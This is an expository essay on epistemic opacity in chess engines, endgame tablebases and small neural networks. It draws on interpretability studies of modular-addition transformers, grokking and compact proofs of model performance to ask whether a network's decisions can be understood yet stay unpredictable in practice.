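# Can a Deep Network's Decisions Be Understood in Principle yet Stay Unpredictable and Uninterpretable in Practice? The Case of Chess Engines

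## The chess-engine example

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a chess position and returns a move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, and serious matches between leading players and engines stopped after Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost one in 2006. For most of this history, programmers wrote chess knowledge into engines by hand. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, an engine built around a deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. DeepMind supplied only the rules of chess, and AlphaZero trained by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the highest-rated engine, it won 155 games and lost 6. DeepMind never released the program, but volunteers rebuilt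 its method in an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero (Leela), whose networks anyone can download and examine.

Imagine a network like these that takes in a board and returns a move. Researchers can inspect every number inside it, and they have learned that it chooses by tracking how pieces and squares relate to one another over several future moves, such as which piece will attack which, or which square a rook will need. (There is evidence that Leela's networks carry information about future moves.) Someone might still make two claims about this network. The prediction claim is that a person who knows the mechanism cannot tell what the network will play in a new position. The meaning claim is that the same knowledge does not tell us what the network's features, or internal signals, stand for. Neither claim relies on chance or on some hidden ingredient. Both concern the difficulty of turning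 fully available information into something a person can use.

### How a network and a search share the work

The usual design of an engine goes back to a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, split the job between an evaluation function, which gives any position a score, and a search, which works through moves and replies to see what scores the two sides can reach. His sample evaluation, in a shortened notation, was:

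score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Δ means White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all weaknesses, and M for the number of legal moves a side has. Suppose White is a knight ahead but has two more doubled pawns than Black and five fewer legal moves. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.5, or 1.5 in White's favour, and anyone can see why from the terms. The search then assumes that both sides play their best moves. It finds Black's most damaging reply to each White move and picks the White move for which that reply does the least damage. The line of best moves for both sides is the principal variation.

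The Stockfish that AlphaZero beat was a much refined version of this plan. The philosopher Paul Grünke compared the two engines in *Chess, Artificial Intelligence, and Epistemic Opacity* (2019), later a chapter of his dissertation, *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (2022). He explains that Stockfish's programmers worked with strong players to choose features such as king safety and pawn structure, and gave each a weight. The program then added up the weighted features. Its search used a shortcut called alpha-beta, which works as follows. Once the program has found a move that secures equality, it can drop any other move as soon as it finds one reply that leaves the opponent better off. If the program looks at good moves early, this cuts the number of positions to evaluate from x to about the square root of x.

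AlphaZero and Leela put a network where the hand-written formula was, and the network does a second job as well. A policy network gives each legal move a probability. A value network estimates who will win from the position. In these engines the two are outputs of one network. The search remains a separate program, here a Monte Carlo tree search: it extends lines of play a position at a time, spends most of its effort on moves that the policy network rates as probable, runs the network on each position it reaches, and carries the resulting estimates back to the move that started the line. Because the policy network narrows the choice so much, AlphaZero made do with about 80,000 positions a second in its 2017 match, against some 70 million for Stockfish. (Stockfish 18, released in 2026, can search over 500 million a second on the best hardware, according to the Stockfish developers.)

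The move an engine plays may therefore differ from the move its network rates highest. The thought experiment concerns the network alone, which converts the board into a set of move probabilities in one pass and plays the most probable move. Even without search, Leela's recent networks reportedly reach grandmaster strength while evaluating one position per move.

### Inside the network

The network receives the board as a set of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (turning negative results into zero, for instance) and passes the results on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every position. Activations are the numbers, or lists of numbers, that the network computes on the way to its output, and they change with the board. Since 2022, Leela's networks have kept one such list for each of the 64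 squares and updated all of them layer by layer.

A feature is a unit or direction in the activations that responds to some property of the input. A unit is one number in the list of activations, and a direction is a fixed weighted sum of several, such as 0.6 times the tenth number minus 0.8 times the fortieth. Suppose this sum is high whenever a knight will be able to attack the enemy queen in two moves, and low otherwise. A researcher might then label the direction "knight can attack queen in two moves".

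To test such a label, researchers often begin by training a probe, a simple model that reads a chosen property off the activations. If the probe can predict from the activations alone whether the knight's attack is coming, they contain that information, but it may not influence the move. So researchers also change activations while the network runs. In patching, they replace an activation with the one the network computed for a different board, perhaps the same position with the knight one square away. In ablation, they remove an activation, typically by setting it to zero or to its average. In steering, they push it along a chosen direction, so that the feature becomes stronger or weaker than the board warrants. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the researchers check how the move probabilities change.

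Reports of such experiments often give the change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a move. This makes effects easier to see on moves to which the network already gives a high probability. With natural logarithms, a rise from 50 to 90 per cent is a change of about 2.2, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent is a change of about 2.4, even though it is much smaller in percentage points.

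### Four things to know, four things to predict

"We know how the network works" can mean any of the following:

- the recipe: how its developers trained it. For AlphaZero this was self-play from random starting weights, with adjustments according to how the games came out;
- the weights: the numbers that training left behind;
- the algorithm: the procedure that those numbers carry out, described at some level above single multiplications;
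- feature meaning: what the internal signals stand for.

A person can have a network's recipe, weights or algorithm without having all three. DeepMind published AlphaZero's recipe but not its weights. Leela's recipe and weights are both public, but having them does not give anyone the algorithm. The thought experiment grants the recipe, the weights and only an outline of the algorithm. This matters because an outline such as "It tracks spatial relations over several moves" could be true of two networks that choose different moves in the same position, so it can't by itself determine which move either will play. A fuller description would rule out more moves, but one that determined every move might be nearly as long as the list of weights.

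We also need to distinguish between kinds of prediction. The result of a game is the easiest to predict. Someone who could not predict any of AlphaZero's moves could still safely bet on it to beat an amateur, and could infer from its record that it would seldom lose to the Stockfish of its day.

The kind of move an engine will play is harder to predict, though far from hopeless. Grünke links two of AlphaZero's habits to the fact that its network estimates the chance of winning rather than the size of the advantage. When far ahead, AlphaZero may simplify the position even if this gives back part of its lead. When behind, it may complicate the position to avoid a clear line that probably loses. At least in hindsight, someone who knew how AlphaZero was built could have expected both habits without looking inside the network. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan also worked from the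 outside, studying AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer*. According to The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, they drew up a taxonomy of patterns that, in their view, set its play apart from that of earlier engines.

The prediction claim is narrower and concerns the engine's exact move in a new position. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, by Shannon's count, so a blind guess succeeds about one time in thirty. A strong player will do much better, because many moves are nearly forced, such as recapturing a piece or getting out of check. Since some predictions will be right, the claim is interesting only if it means that knowing the mechanism adds little to the success rate a good player would have had anyway.

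A researcher can also try to predict the effect of an intervention, such as whether the queen sacrifice will still be the network's top choice after a particular activation is ablated. Someone could become good at this and remain poor at predicting the next move, since the experiment varies one part of the network while the move depends on all the parts at once.

### "In principle" and "in practice"

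Taken literally, the prediction claim is false. The same board and the same weights yield the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Grünke notes that one could in principle do all of an engine's calculations with pen and paper, and anyone who did this for our network would know its next move. But the calculations would take absurdly long. Grünke puts the number of weights in AlphaZero's network in the millions. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, a million multiplications take eleven and a half days. Evaluating a single position once would take even longer, because the network reuses many of its weights on different parts of the board.

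Shannon ran into the same gap in the game itself. Perfect play is possible in principle: consider every move, every reply and so on to the end of every game, then work backward from the results. With about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves and forty such pairs in a game, he arrived at 10^120 variations, and he reckoned that a machine checking one per microsecond would need over 10^90 years for its first move. (His own figures actually give about 10^106 years, which hardly softens the point.)

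"In principle", then, means possible given unlimited time, and "in practice" means possible for a person with limited time and memory. An ordinary computer can run the network and report its move almost at once, but this produces the move without requiring anyone to predict it from an understanding of the mechanism. The claim that the network is unpredictable in practice is therefore defensible only if it is about what people can work out from the mechanism without running the whole network.

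Philosophers discuss this gap as epistemic opacity. In the standard definition, from Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, makes the "in practice" sense explicit by considering whether the responsible person can survey the steps from input to output "in a timely manner". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys' definition is too narrow. The chess network gives this objection some support, because we can easily imagine someone who has gone through every step and still doesn't know what a feature stands for.

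### A difference of kind or of degree

Humphreys' two notions of opacity both depend on the agent studying the process. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke (2019) add a notion that is independent of the agent. They call a process fundamentally opaque if no agent of any nature could ever obtain all the relevant information about it, and they call all other opacity contingent. Their test case is Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that can do any amount of calculation instantly. Opacity that comes from the sheer quantity of arithmetic is therefore contingent, because the demon could do all of it.

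Grünke applies the test to classical Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both perform far more calculations than anyone could follow, and they differ in this respect only in amount. Stockfish's own programmers cannot confidently predict its moves, but they can reconstruct a surprising move afterwards by looking up which evaluations led to it and how each named feature scored. Deep Blue's programmers did this when a bug produced an odd move in the first game of the 1997 match, and they then fixed the bug. With AlphaZero, Grünke argues, programmers would not know what to change, because nobody chose its features or can say with confidence what they are. He calls this model-opacity, holds that it differs in kind from the opacity of long calculations, and cautiously concludes that it seems to be fundamental. Boge has since framed the open question in similar terms, as one about what such a system has learned.

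If Grünke is right, the meaning claim is stronger than it looked, and features would resist interpretation even in principle. But by his own test, some of his evidence shows only a contingent limit. He writes that there is no way to predict what a change to a single weight would do. The demon could predict it, and anyone with a laptop can find the effect on a given board by changing the weight and running the network again. Programmers lack a method for choosing a change that will produce a desired effect, and better tools might supply one.

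His argument about descriptions is harder to dismiss. A chess position can be described in endlessly many ways, and many of these descriptions differ only in rare cases. Nobody can be sure of having thought of the right one, and unlimited computing power does not help with thinking of it. But chess has a finite number of positions, roughly 10^43 by Shannon's estimate, so the demon could check any proposed description of a feature against all of them. If two descriptions agree on every possible board, it is not obvious what remains to be known, though a philosopher who thinks that meaning involves more than a match between signal and property may object. The demon cannot guarantee that an accurate description is short or uses words a chess player would recognise. But that is as much a limitation of chess players as a property of the network, so model-opacity looks like a stubborn case of contingent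 opacity. On this reading, opacity comes in degrees. Classical Stockfish has less of it than AlphaZero because its programmers fixed the meaning of each feature in advance.

In August 2020 the Stockfish developers introduced a neural evaluation, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), at first alongside the classical formula. This small network supplies scores to the same alpha-beta style of search. Its original inputs recorded where each piece stood relative to the king, and Stockfish 18 added inputs for threats. The programmers chose those inputs and know what each one is, but training determines how the later layers use them. When today's Stockfish prefers one quiet move to another, a person can still follow the search down to the positions that decided the choice, but can no longer break the scores of those positions down into a sum of named terms.

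## Endgame tables that masters could not follow

Long before chess engines used neural networks, people could have a complete chess mechanism and still not understand it. The clearest cases are endgame tables, also called tablebases, which list every possible position with a given small set of pieces, along with the result under best play and usually the number of moves to checkmate. To choose a move, a program looks up the position after each legal move and picks the best one. Nobody trains such a table, and every entry has a clear meaning, such as "White mates in 23 moves".

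### Working backward from checkmate

The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed the method in 1965. A program generates every possible position with the chosen pieces, assigns each checkmate a distance of 0, and then works backward one ply (a move by one side) at a time.

Here is a small part of the table for king and queen against king. With White's king on c6, Black's king on b8 and the queen on b7, Black is in checkmate, because the queen covers every square the king could flee to and White's king protects the queen. It is also checkmate if Black's king is on d8 and the queen is on d7. Both positions get a 0. If the queen is on h7 instead and White is to move, it can mate on b7 when Black's king is on b8, or on d7 when Black's king is on d8, so these two positions get a 1. With the queen still on h7, Black's king on c8 and Black to move, the king can go only to b8 or d8. Both moves reach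 a position marked 1, so this position gets a 2. The same position with White's king on c5 and White to move gets a 3, because White has no immediate mate but can play Kc6 to reach the position marked 2. A chess player would call this mate in two.

White needs only one good move, whereas Black is lost only if every legal move loses. If d is the distance to mate in ply, then in positions that White wins:

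White to move: d = 1 + the smallest d among the winning positions White can reach

Black to move: d = 1 + the largest d among the positions Black can reach

The program stops when it can mark no more positions. Once it has marked any wins for Black in the same way, all the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead into a table with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first. Some tables store the distance to the next winning capture instead of the distance to mate, so a program using one may take a rook even when leaving it would lead to a faster mate.

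Symmetry shortens the lists. Without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's result, so the lists have to cover only ten squares for Black's king. With about 60 squares left for White's king and 62 for the queen, there are 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, a few hundred of them illegal or duplicates. Each extra piece multiplies the total by about 60. Adding a rook for Black brings it to about 2.2 million, or about 4.5 million if we count each arrangement twice, once for each side to move.

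### Queen against rook

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed this table in the 1970s. Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence group in Edinburgh, called the method "hammer and tongs" in *Human Window on the World* (1985), because the machine had calculated what to do in each of four million positions. He was especially interested in what happened when strong players played against it.

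Chess players had long considered the ending a win for the queen, and Edward Freeborough edited a 130-page book about it in 1895. At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, the International Masters Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to demonstrate the win against Thompson's table. Both failed despite many attempts, according to Michie's account, which van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes. They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not tell them, because the table contained only moves and the program had, in Michie's phrase, "no conceptual interface".

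In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against a rook defended by Belle, a Bell Laboratories chess machine that chose its moves from an endgame table. With perfect play he could have won the rook or given mate within 31 moves. He had some room for error because the fifty-move rule allows a draw only after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 45 moves Browne saw that he would not win in time and conceded the draw. He studied the ending and played a second game later that month, this time capturing the rook on move 50, the last one available to him. The second game started from a different position, so the results don't measure how much he had learned. In *Browne v Belle*, a set of notes on Chess.com, DavidMMIX points out that Browne repeatedly used zugzwang in the last 16 moves. Zugzwang is a position in which every legal move harms the player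 who must move, but passing would be safe if the rules allowed it.

The standard example comes from the eighteenth-century master Philidor. White has the king on c6 and the queen on a5, and Black has the king on b8 and the rook on b7. If Black is to move, the defence fails. For example, if the rook goes to b1, White gives a series of checks that ends with the queen attacking both king and rook. If White is to move, White wants to reach the same position with Black to move. The queen does this by checking on e5 and then on a1 before returning to a5, while Black's king steps to a8 and back. A player who understands this trick can look for it in other positions. Thompson's table gives the correct move at every step, but it contains nothing that corresponds to the idea of losing a move on purpose.

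This also helps explain why the table's defence looked wrong to experts. Players learn the ending as a series of set-ups, in which the rook holds the fourth, third or second rank from the edge and the side with the queen forces the defender from one set-up to the next until Philidor's position arises. A program playing from the table instead chooses the move that postpones defeat the longest, even if it gains only a single move and leaves the rook on a square with no evident purpose. Van Emden and Vellino note that an optimal move given without reasons may look like a mistake to a master.

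The attacker's best moves can look just as odd. In his newspaper column, *Mark Rubery Chess*, Rubery challenges readers to beat a third-rank defence that the tables show to be mate in 19. In one such position, the winning move takes the queen off the seventh rank and back toward the centre. Grandmasters still had trouble long after Browne's games. In 2001 Peter Svidler had a queen against Boris Gelfand's rook and could have won in 13 moves, but the game ended in a draw under the fifty-move rule.

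### Mates in hundreds of moves

Bigger tables overturned some accepted theory. In 1763, the Italian writer Giovanni Lolli judged queen against two bishops a general draw, and this view stood until Thompson found a win that takes 71 moves (Stiller, *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, 1996). People found the winning procedures in some of these five-piece endings hard to understand even with the complete solution. Stiller's program then found a win with rook and knight against two knights that takes 243 moves to reach a decisive capture. Later calculations put mate at move 262, the longest with six pieces or fewer.

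The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. Researchers at Moscow State University found it in 2012 while computing a table on a supercomputer. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions. The eight-piece tables are still unfinished in 2026, and the longest win so far, which Marc Bourzutschky found in 2021, takes 584 moves. That count ends at mate, a winning capture or a promotion, whichever comes first, so it is not directly comparable with the 549. Under the fifty-move rule, wins this long would normally be draws. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of Stiller's long wins and thought that a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

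A person can still get the result right without being able to follow the moves. The Latvian player Friedrich Amelung claimed in the 1900s that two knights had no hope against rook and bishop. Max Euwe, a former world champion, rejected this in 1940. The tables largely support Amelung, since the side with the rook wins about 95 per cent of the positions. A careful analyst could thus predict who wins decades before anyone could have produced the moves.

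### Turning tables into rules

If a table is hard to follow because it holds millions of separate facts, we could try to replace them with rules. Van Emden and Vellino describe a method that collects all the positions in which the table gives the same move, uses machine learning to find features that distinguish them from other positions, and stores a rule in place of the list. The resulting program needs far less memory and a little more calculation.

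Ross Quinlan, a pioneer of machine learning, used rook against knight as a test case in work he published in 1979 and 1983. His method produced decision trees, which are branching series of questions about a position. Each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict, such as that the knight's side is lost. To grow a tree, a program starts with positions with known verdicts and finds the question that best separates them by verdict. Suppose 50 of 100 positions are lost. One question splits the positions into two groups, one with 45 lost and 5 safe and the other with 5 lost and 45 safe, while another question leaves 25 of each in both groups. The program chooses the first question because the answer reveals much more about the verdict. It then repeats the procedure inside each group until every group contains only one verdict.

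Quinlan's trees gave correct verdicts, but chess experts could not make sense of them, perhaps because of how such trees are built. A branch might test how far the knight is from its king, then whether the rook is on the edge, then whether the two kings are on the same file. Each test uses ordinary chess terms, but the program puts them in this order because it happened to sort the remaining positions well. The combination need not match any plan or threat that a player would recognise, so knowing what every feature in a procedure means is not enough to understand the procedure.

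Alen Shapiro's remedy, structured induction, brought the expert in earlier. The expert divided the problem into smaller ones and named them, and the program built a small decision tree for each. A tree at the top then combined their results. In an ending with a knight, for instance, "Is the knight trapped?" could be a single question in the top tree, and a separate tree would determine the answer. An expert can check such a rule piece by piece and say what each piece contributes. But the names and divisions come from the expert, so the method helps little when no expert yet has the right concepts, as seems to be the case with the 549-move mate.

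Michie treated this as a general problem for machine learning. Researchers usually wanted programs to deliver information that was more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper and faster to obtain. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) added that the user should be able to understand it.

### The human window

Michie called the range of rules that people can use the "human window". A rule in this range must be small enough to memorize and require no more calculation than a person can manage. A pure table is too large to memorize, and a pure search requires too much calculation.

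Van Emden and Vellino class Thompson's table as something humans can execute but not understand, because someone with a printed copy could look up a move as easily as a telephone number. A player at the board cannot consult a copy and would have to memorise the table. At ten seconds an entry, without sleeping or forgetting, memorising four million entries would take about 463 days, and memorising the seven-piece tables would take over 130 million years.

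Pure search makes almost no demand on memory. It needs only the rules of chess and the assumption that whatever is good for one side is bad for the other, and anyone can understand why it works. The trouble is the calculation. Suppose that the queen's side has ten plausible moves at each turn and the defender has five that do not lose the rook at once. Each pair of moves then multiplies the number of lines by 50. Looking three moves ahead for each side already means 125,000 lines, and looking 31 moves ahead means 50^31, or about 5 × 10^52. Alpha-beta at its most efficient would reduce this to roughly 10^31, which at one line per second still takes about 3 × 10^23 years. (The saving falls short of a square root because one side has more moves to choose from than the other.)

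Most of those lines pass through the same few million positions, so a searcher could avoid nearly all the work by recording the result for each position. Michie introduced this technique, called memoization, in 1968. But the recorded results are the same table again, so the searcher saves time only by using enough memory to store it.

A good player's knowledge of the ending lies between storing every position and calculating every line. "Force the king to the edge, then reach Philidor's position with Black to move" takes up little memory and leaves only short calculations. Michie took a similar approach with his "advice language", in which an expert broke the ending into a series of goals and the program searched only as far as the next one. Van Emden and Vellino argue that such programs also strike the best balance between memory and processing, so concepts can arise just from the need to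 save resources. They concede that the argument needs an imaginary market in very weak computers, since even the cheapest real one can hold the full table for this ending. Quinlan's trees, which were also far more compact than a table, raise a further doubt because they show that compression does not guarantee that people will understand the result.

Michie's concern went beyond chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to override it in an emergency. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to step in when it was working well, and after learning to leave it alone, they failed to step in when necessary. Michie chose chess endgames for experiments in designing programs that people could supervise.

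### Does a table decide anything?

One may object that an endgame table is only a list of answers, not a decision mechanism. Berliner and Day asked for the ideas behind the defence, but the table contained none, whereas a network may have ideas that are hard to extract. Van Emden and Vellino accept much of this objection. They compare the table to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, and agree that looking up a move involves no thought.

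The objection is right about the look-up, but the program that filled the table had to compare the consequences of every move. A full search forward from the board would make the same choices, except where several moves are equally good. That search is not a list of answers, yet its play would have puzzled Berliner and Day just as much. Quinlan's trees are even less like a list, since they classify a position by testing its properties. The table is therefore a poor model of a neural network, but people can also fail to understand a procedure that does make decisions.

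The table also shows that the two claims about the chess network are separate. Its users can have the recipe, all the stored numbers, the procedure for choosing a move and the meaning of each entry. They still cannot tell what it will play in a difficult position without looking it up or doing an enormous calculation. The prediction claim can therefore hold without a neural network, and even where the meaning claim fails. The masters in Toronto lacked a short account that linked the entries to one another and that they could apply to the next position.

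A network that plays all of chess cannot be a table of this kind. Chess has vastly more positions than such a network has weights, so training must have produced a procedure that also works on positions outside the training data. That procedure could be as easy to follow as Philidor's trick or as baffling as one of Quinlan's trees, and we cannot tell which from its compactness alone.

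## A network that adds numbers

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and return the remainder after division by 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They worked out the network's algorithm from its weights, and it is much closer to Philidor's trick than to one of Quinlan's trees.

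The network is a transformer, the type used in today's language models. A step called attention passes information between parts of the input, which here lets the network combine information about the two numbers. After a layer of 512 ordinary units, the network computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers and returns the one with the highest score. It has more than 200,000 weights.

The researchers trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all the training sums correctly but failed on most of the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Since the network had never trained on those other sums, it must have learned a way of adding.

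### Addition by rotation

The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and repeats this at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle when k is 1, but are 14/113 of a full turn apart when k is 14. This network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It learned them in training, and other training runs end with different sets.

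To add a and b, the network has to find the angle of their sum. School trigonometry supplies the formulas:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the network then turns the result back by the angle of c, which gives cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1 if c is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The final score adds up the five frequencies:

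score(c) = sum over the five values of k of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

(In the real network each frequency has its own weight. The figures below treat the weights as equal.)

For 100 + 20, the right answer, 7, scores 1 at each of the five frequencies, or 5 in total. The neighbouring answer, 8, scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 23 and 104, which are each sixteen places from 7 on the 113-hour clock and each score about 2.6.

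A single frequency would separate the answers much less clearly. At frequency 14, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so the wrong answer 15, which is eight steps from the right one, scores 0.998 against the right answer's 1. A little noise could reverse their order. Every frequency gives some wrong answers scores this close, but those answers differ between frequencies, so only the correct answer scores highly at all five.

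### How well the formula fits

Nanda and colleagues fitted one weight per frequency and compared the formula with the network's scores for every possible answer to every sum, about 1.4 million scores. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of their variance, on a scale where 0 per cent is no better than using the average score every time and 100 per cent reproduces every difference between the scores. The formula needs only ten numbers, the five frequencies and their weights.

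The intermediate steps also seemed to match. Ten directions in the activations of the 512 units have values that closely follow the cosine and sine of w(a+b) at the five frequencies, so a person can write down exactly what these features mean. A formula with a single frequency accounts for over 85 per cent of the variance in 433 of the units.

The researchers used ablations to test whether the network relied on these frequencies. They measured the loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing nearly everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent, but the loss was already only 0.00000024, so the change made almost no practical difference. The opposite test gave stronger evidence, because removing the ten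 directions from the activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

Anyone who can add can predict nearly all of the network's answers without knowing the mechanism. The mechanism is useful for predicting other things, such as the scores of wrong answers, the effects of ablations and part of the course of training. During the long period when the network still failed on unseen sums, the researchers tested how well it did when they kept only the five frequencies. Its performance on this test was already improving thousands of passes before its ordinary accuracy jumped. The network had been developing the rotation method alongside the memorised answers, and the jump came when weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers.

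This was hindsight, because the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network and could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually apply such measures retroactively, though it regards grokking as the setting where the approach has worked most completely. It also says that understanding the mechanism has led to some predictions made in advance. Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition between memorising and a general method that needs smaller weights. From this they correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method loses it after further training on too few examples.

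An observer can predict this network's output by adding the numbers, but no such shortcut gives the next move of a chess network like Leela.

### The clock and the pizza

The formula for the scores does not specify how the network computes the angle of the sum from a and b. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method described above the Clock and reported that similar networks use a different one, the Pizza. They studied addition modulo 59.

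The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines together, which attention can do. The Pizza only averages the positions of the two numbers and uses the midpoint's location. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 all make 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from the centre to 3. The midpoint of 8 and 10, which also make 6 on a clock, lies on the same line extended towards 9. The line through 3 and 9 therefore represents 6, and every other answer has its own line. The network only needs to find which pair of opposite slices of the circle contains the midpoint.

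This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair makes 6 and the second makes 8. The formula for the Pizza's score has an extra factor that reflects the problem:

score(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)), added over the frequencies

The factor is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they are exactly opposite. Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas on a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant, so that it couldn't multiply. With only one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network's errors also occurred where the Pizza formula predicted, at particular differences between a and b. The network answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4 per cent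 with three, because each circle works at some of the differences where the others fail.

So two networks can give the same answers by what look like different procedures, and nobody could tell from the answers alone which network used which. Many of the networks did something different from both. In runs that varied the networks' width and attention, only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that had learned the task placed the numbers on circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study. They defined a circle strictly, so some of these arrangements may have been nearly circular.

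Two papers from 2025 dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had trained. They analysed all the units with the same frequency together instead of one by one. In both networks, the input to these units was a sum of a cosine for a and a cosine for b, as in the Pizza, and more than 99 per cent of its variance fit on the same flat disc. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

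McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the networks share an algorithm resembling the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way of identifying a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. A prime like 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so a network uses a looser method. Each unit becomes active for a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the correct answer lies in the right group at every frequency.

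They also prove a formula for how many frequencies this takes. Suppose we pick frequencies at random and want a 90 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score. Six frequencies are then enough for addition modulo 113, and thirteen for addition modulo a million. A full addition table modulo a million would have a trillion entries, but the description of the network barely grows by comparison because it captures the regularity in the table.

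This revision does not change the formula for the final scores, and McCracken and colleagues use the same sum of cosines in their proof. The dispute is about the middle step. It shows that a formula can predict a network's output very well while researchers are still wrong, or at least divided, about how the network produces it. The dispute took more than two years to emerge for one of the simplest networks anyone has studied, so we should be cautious about accounts of much larger ones.

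### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If an explanation accounts for 95 per cent of the variance, the other 5 per cent could still contain serious mistakes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, using the explanation to prove a guarantee about the network. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. On average the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. In these networks, attention to a number rises by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of 1, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much as 49, and the network then copies the number that gets the most.

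Most of each proof is a calculation. A program computes a number from the network's weights, and a short mathematical argument shows that the network's true accuracy can't be lower than that number. The researchers measured a proof's length by counting the calculation's arithmetic operations. Someone who understands nothing about the network can still prove its exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs.

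A little understanding of the network makes this much shorter. Attention blends the contributions of the four input numbers into a weighted average. Therefore, if the network finds the maximum of 5, 5, 50, 12 and of 20, 20, 50, 12, it will also find the maximum of 5, 20, 50, 12. (The full condition also covers inputs in which 50 or 12 appears more than once.) The proof then needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

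| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Avoid checking every set of three | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour, if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold. Without any understanding of the network, that is 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The second proof cuts this to about 16,000 and is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is sixteen times shorter than the second but guarantees only 70 per cent. Some of the 102 strategies the researchers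 tried guaranteed practically nothing.

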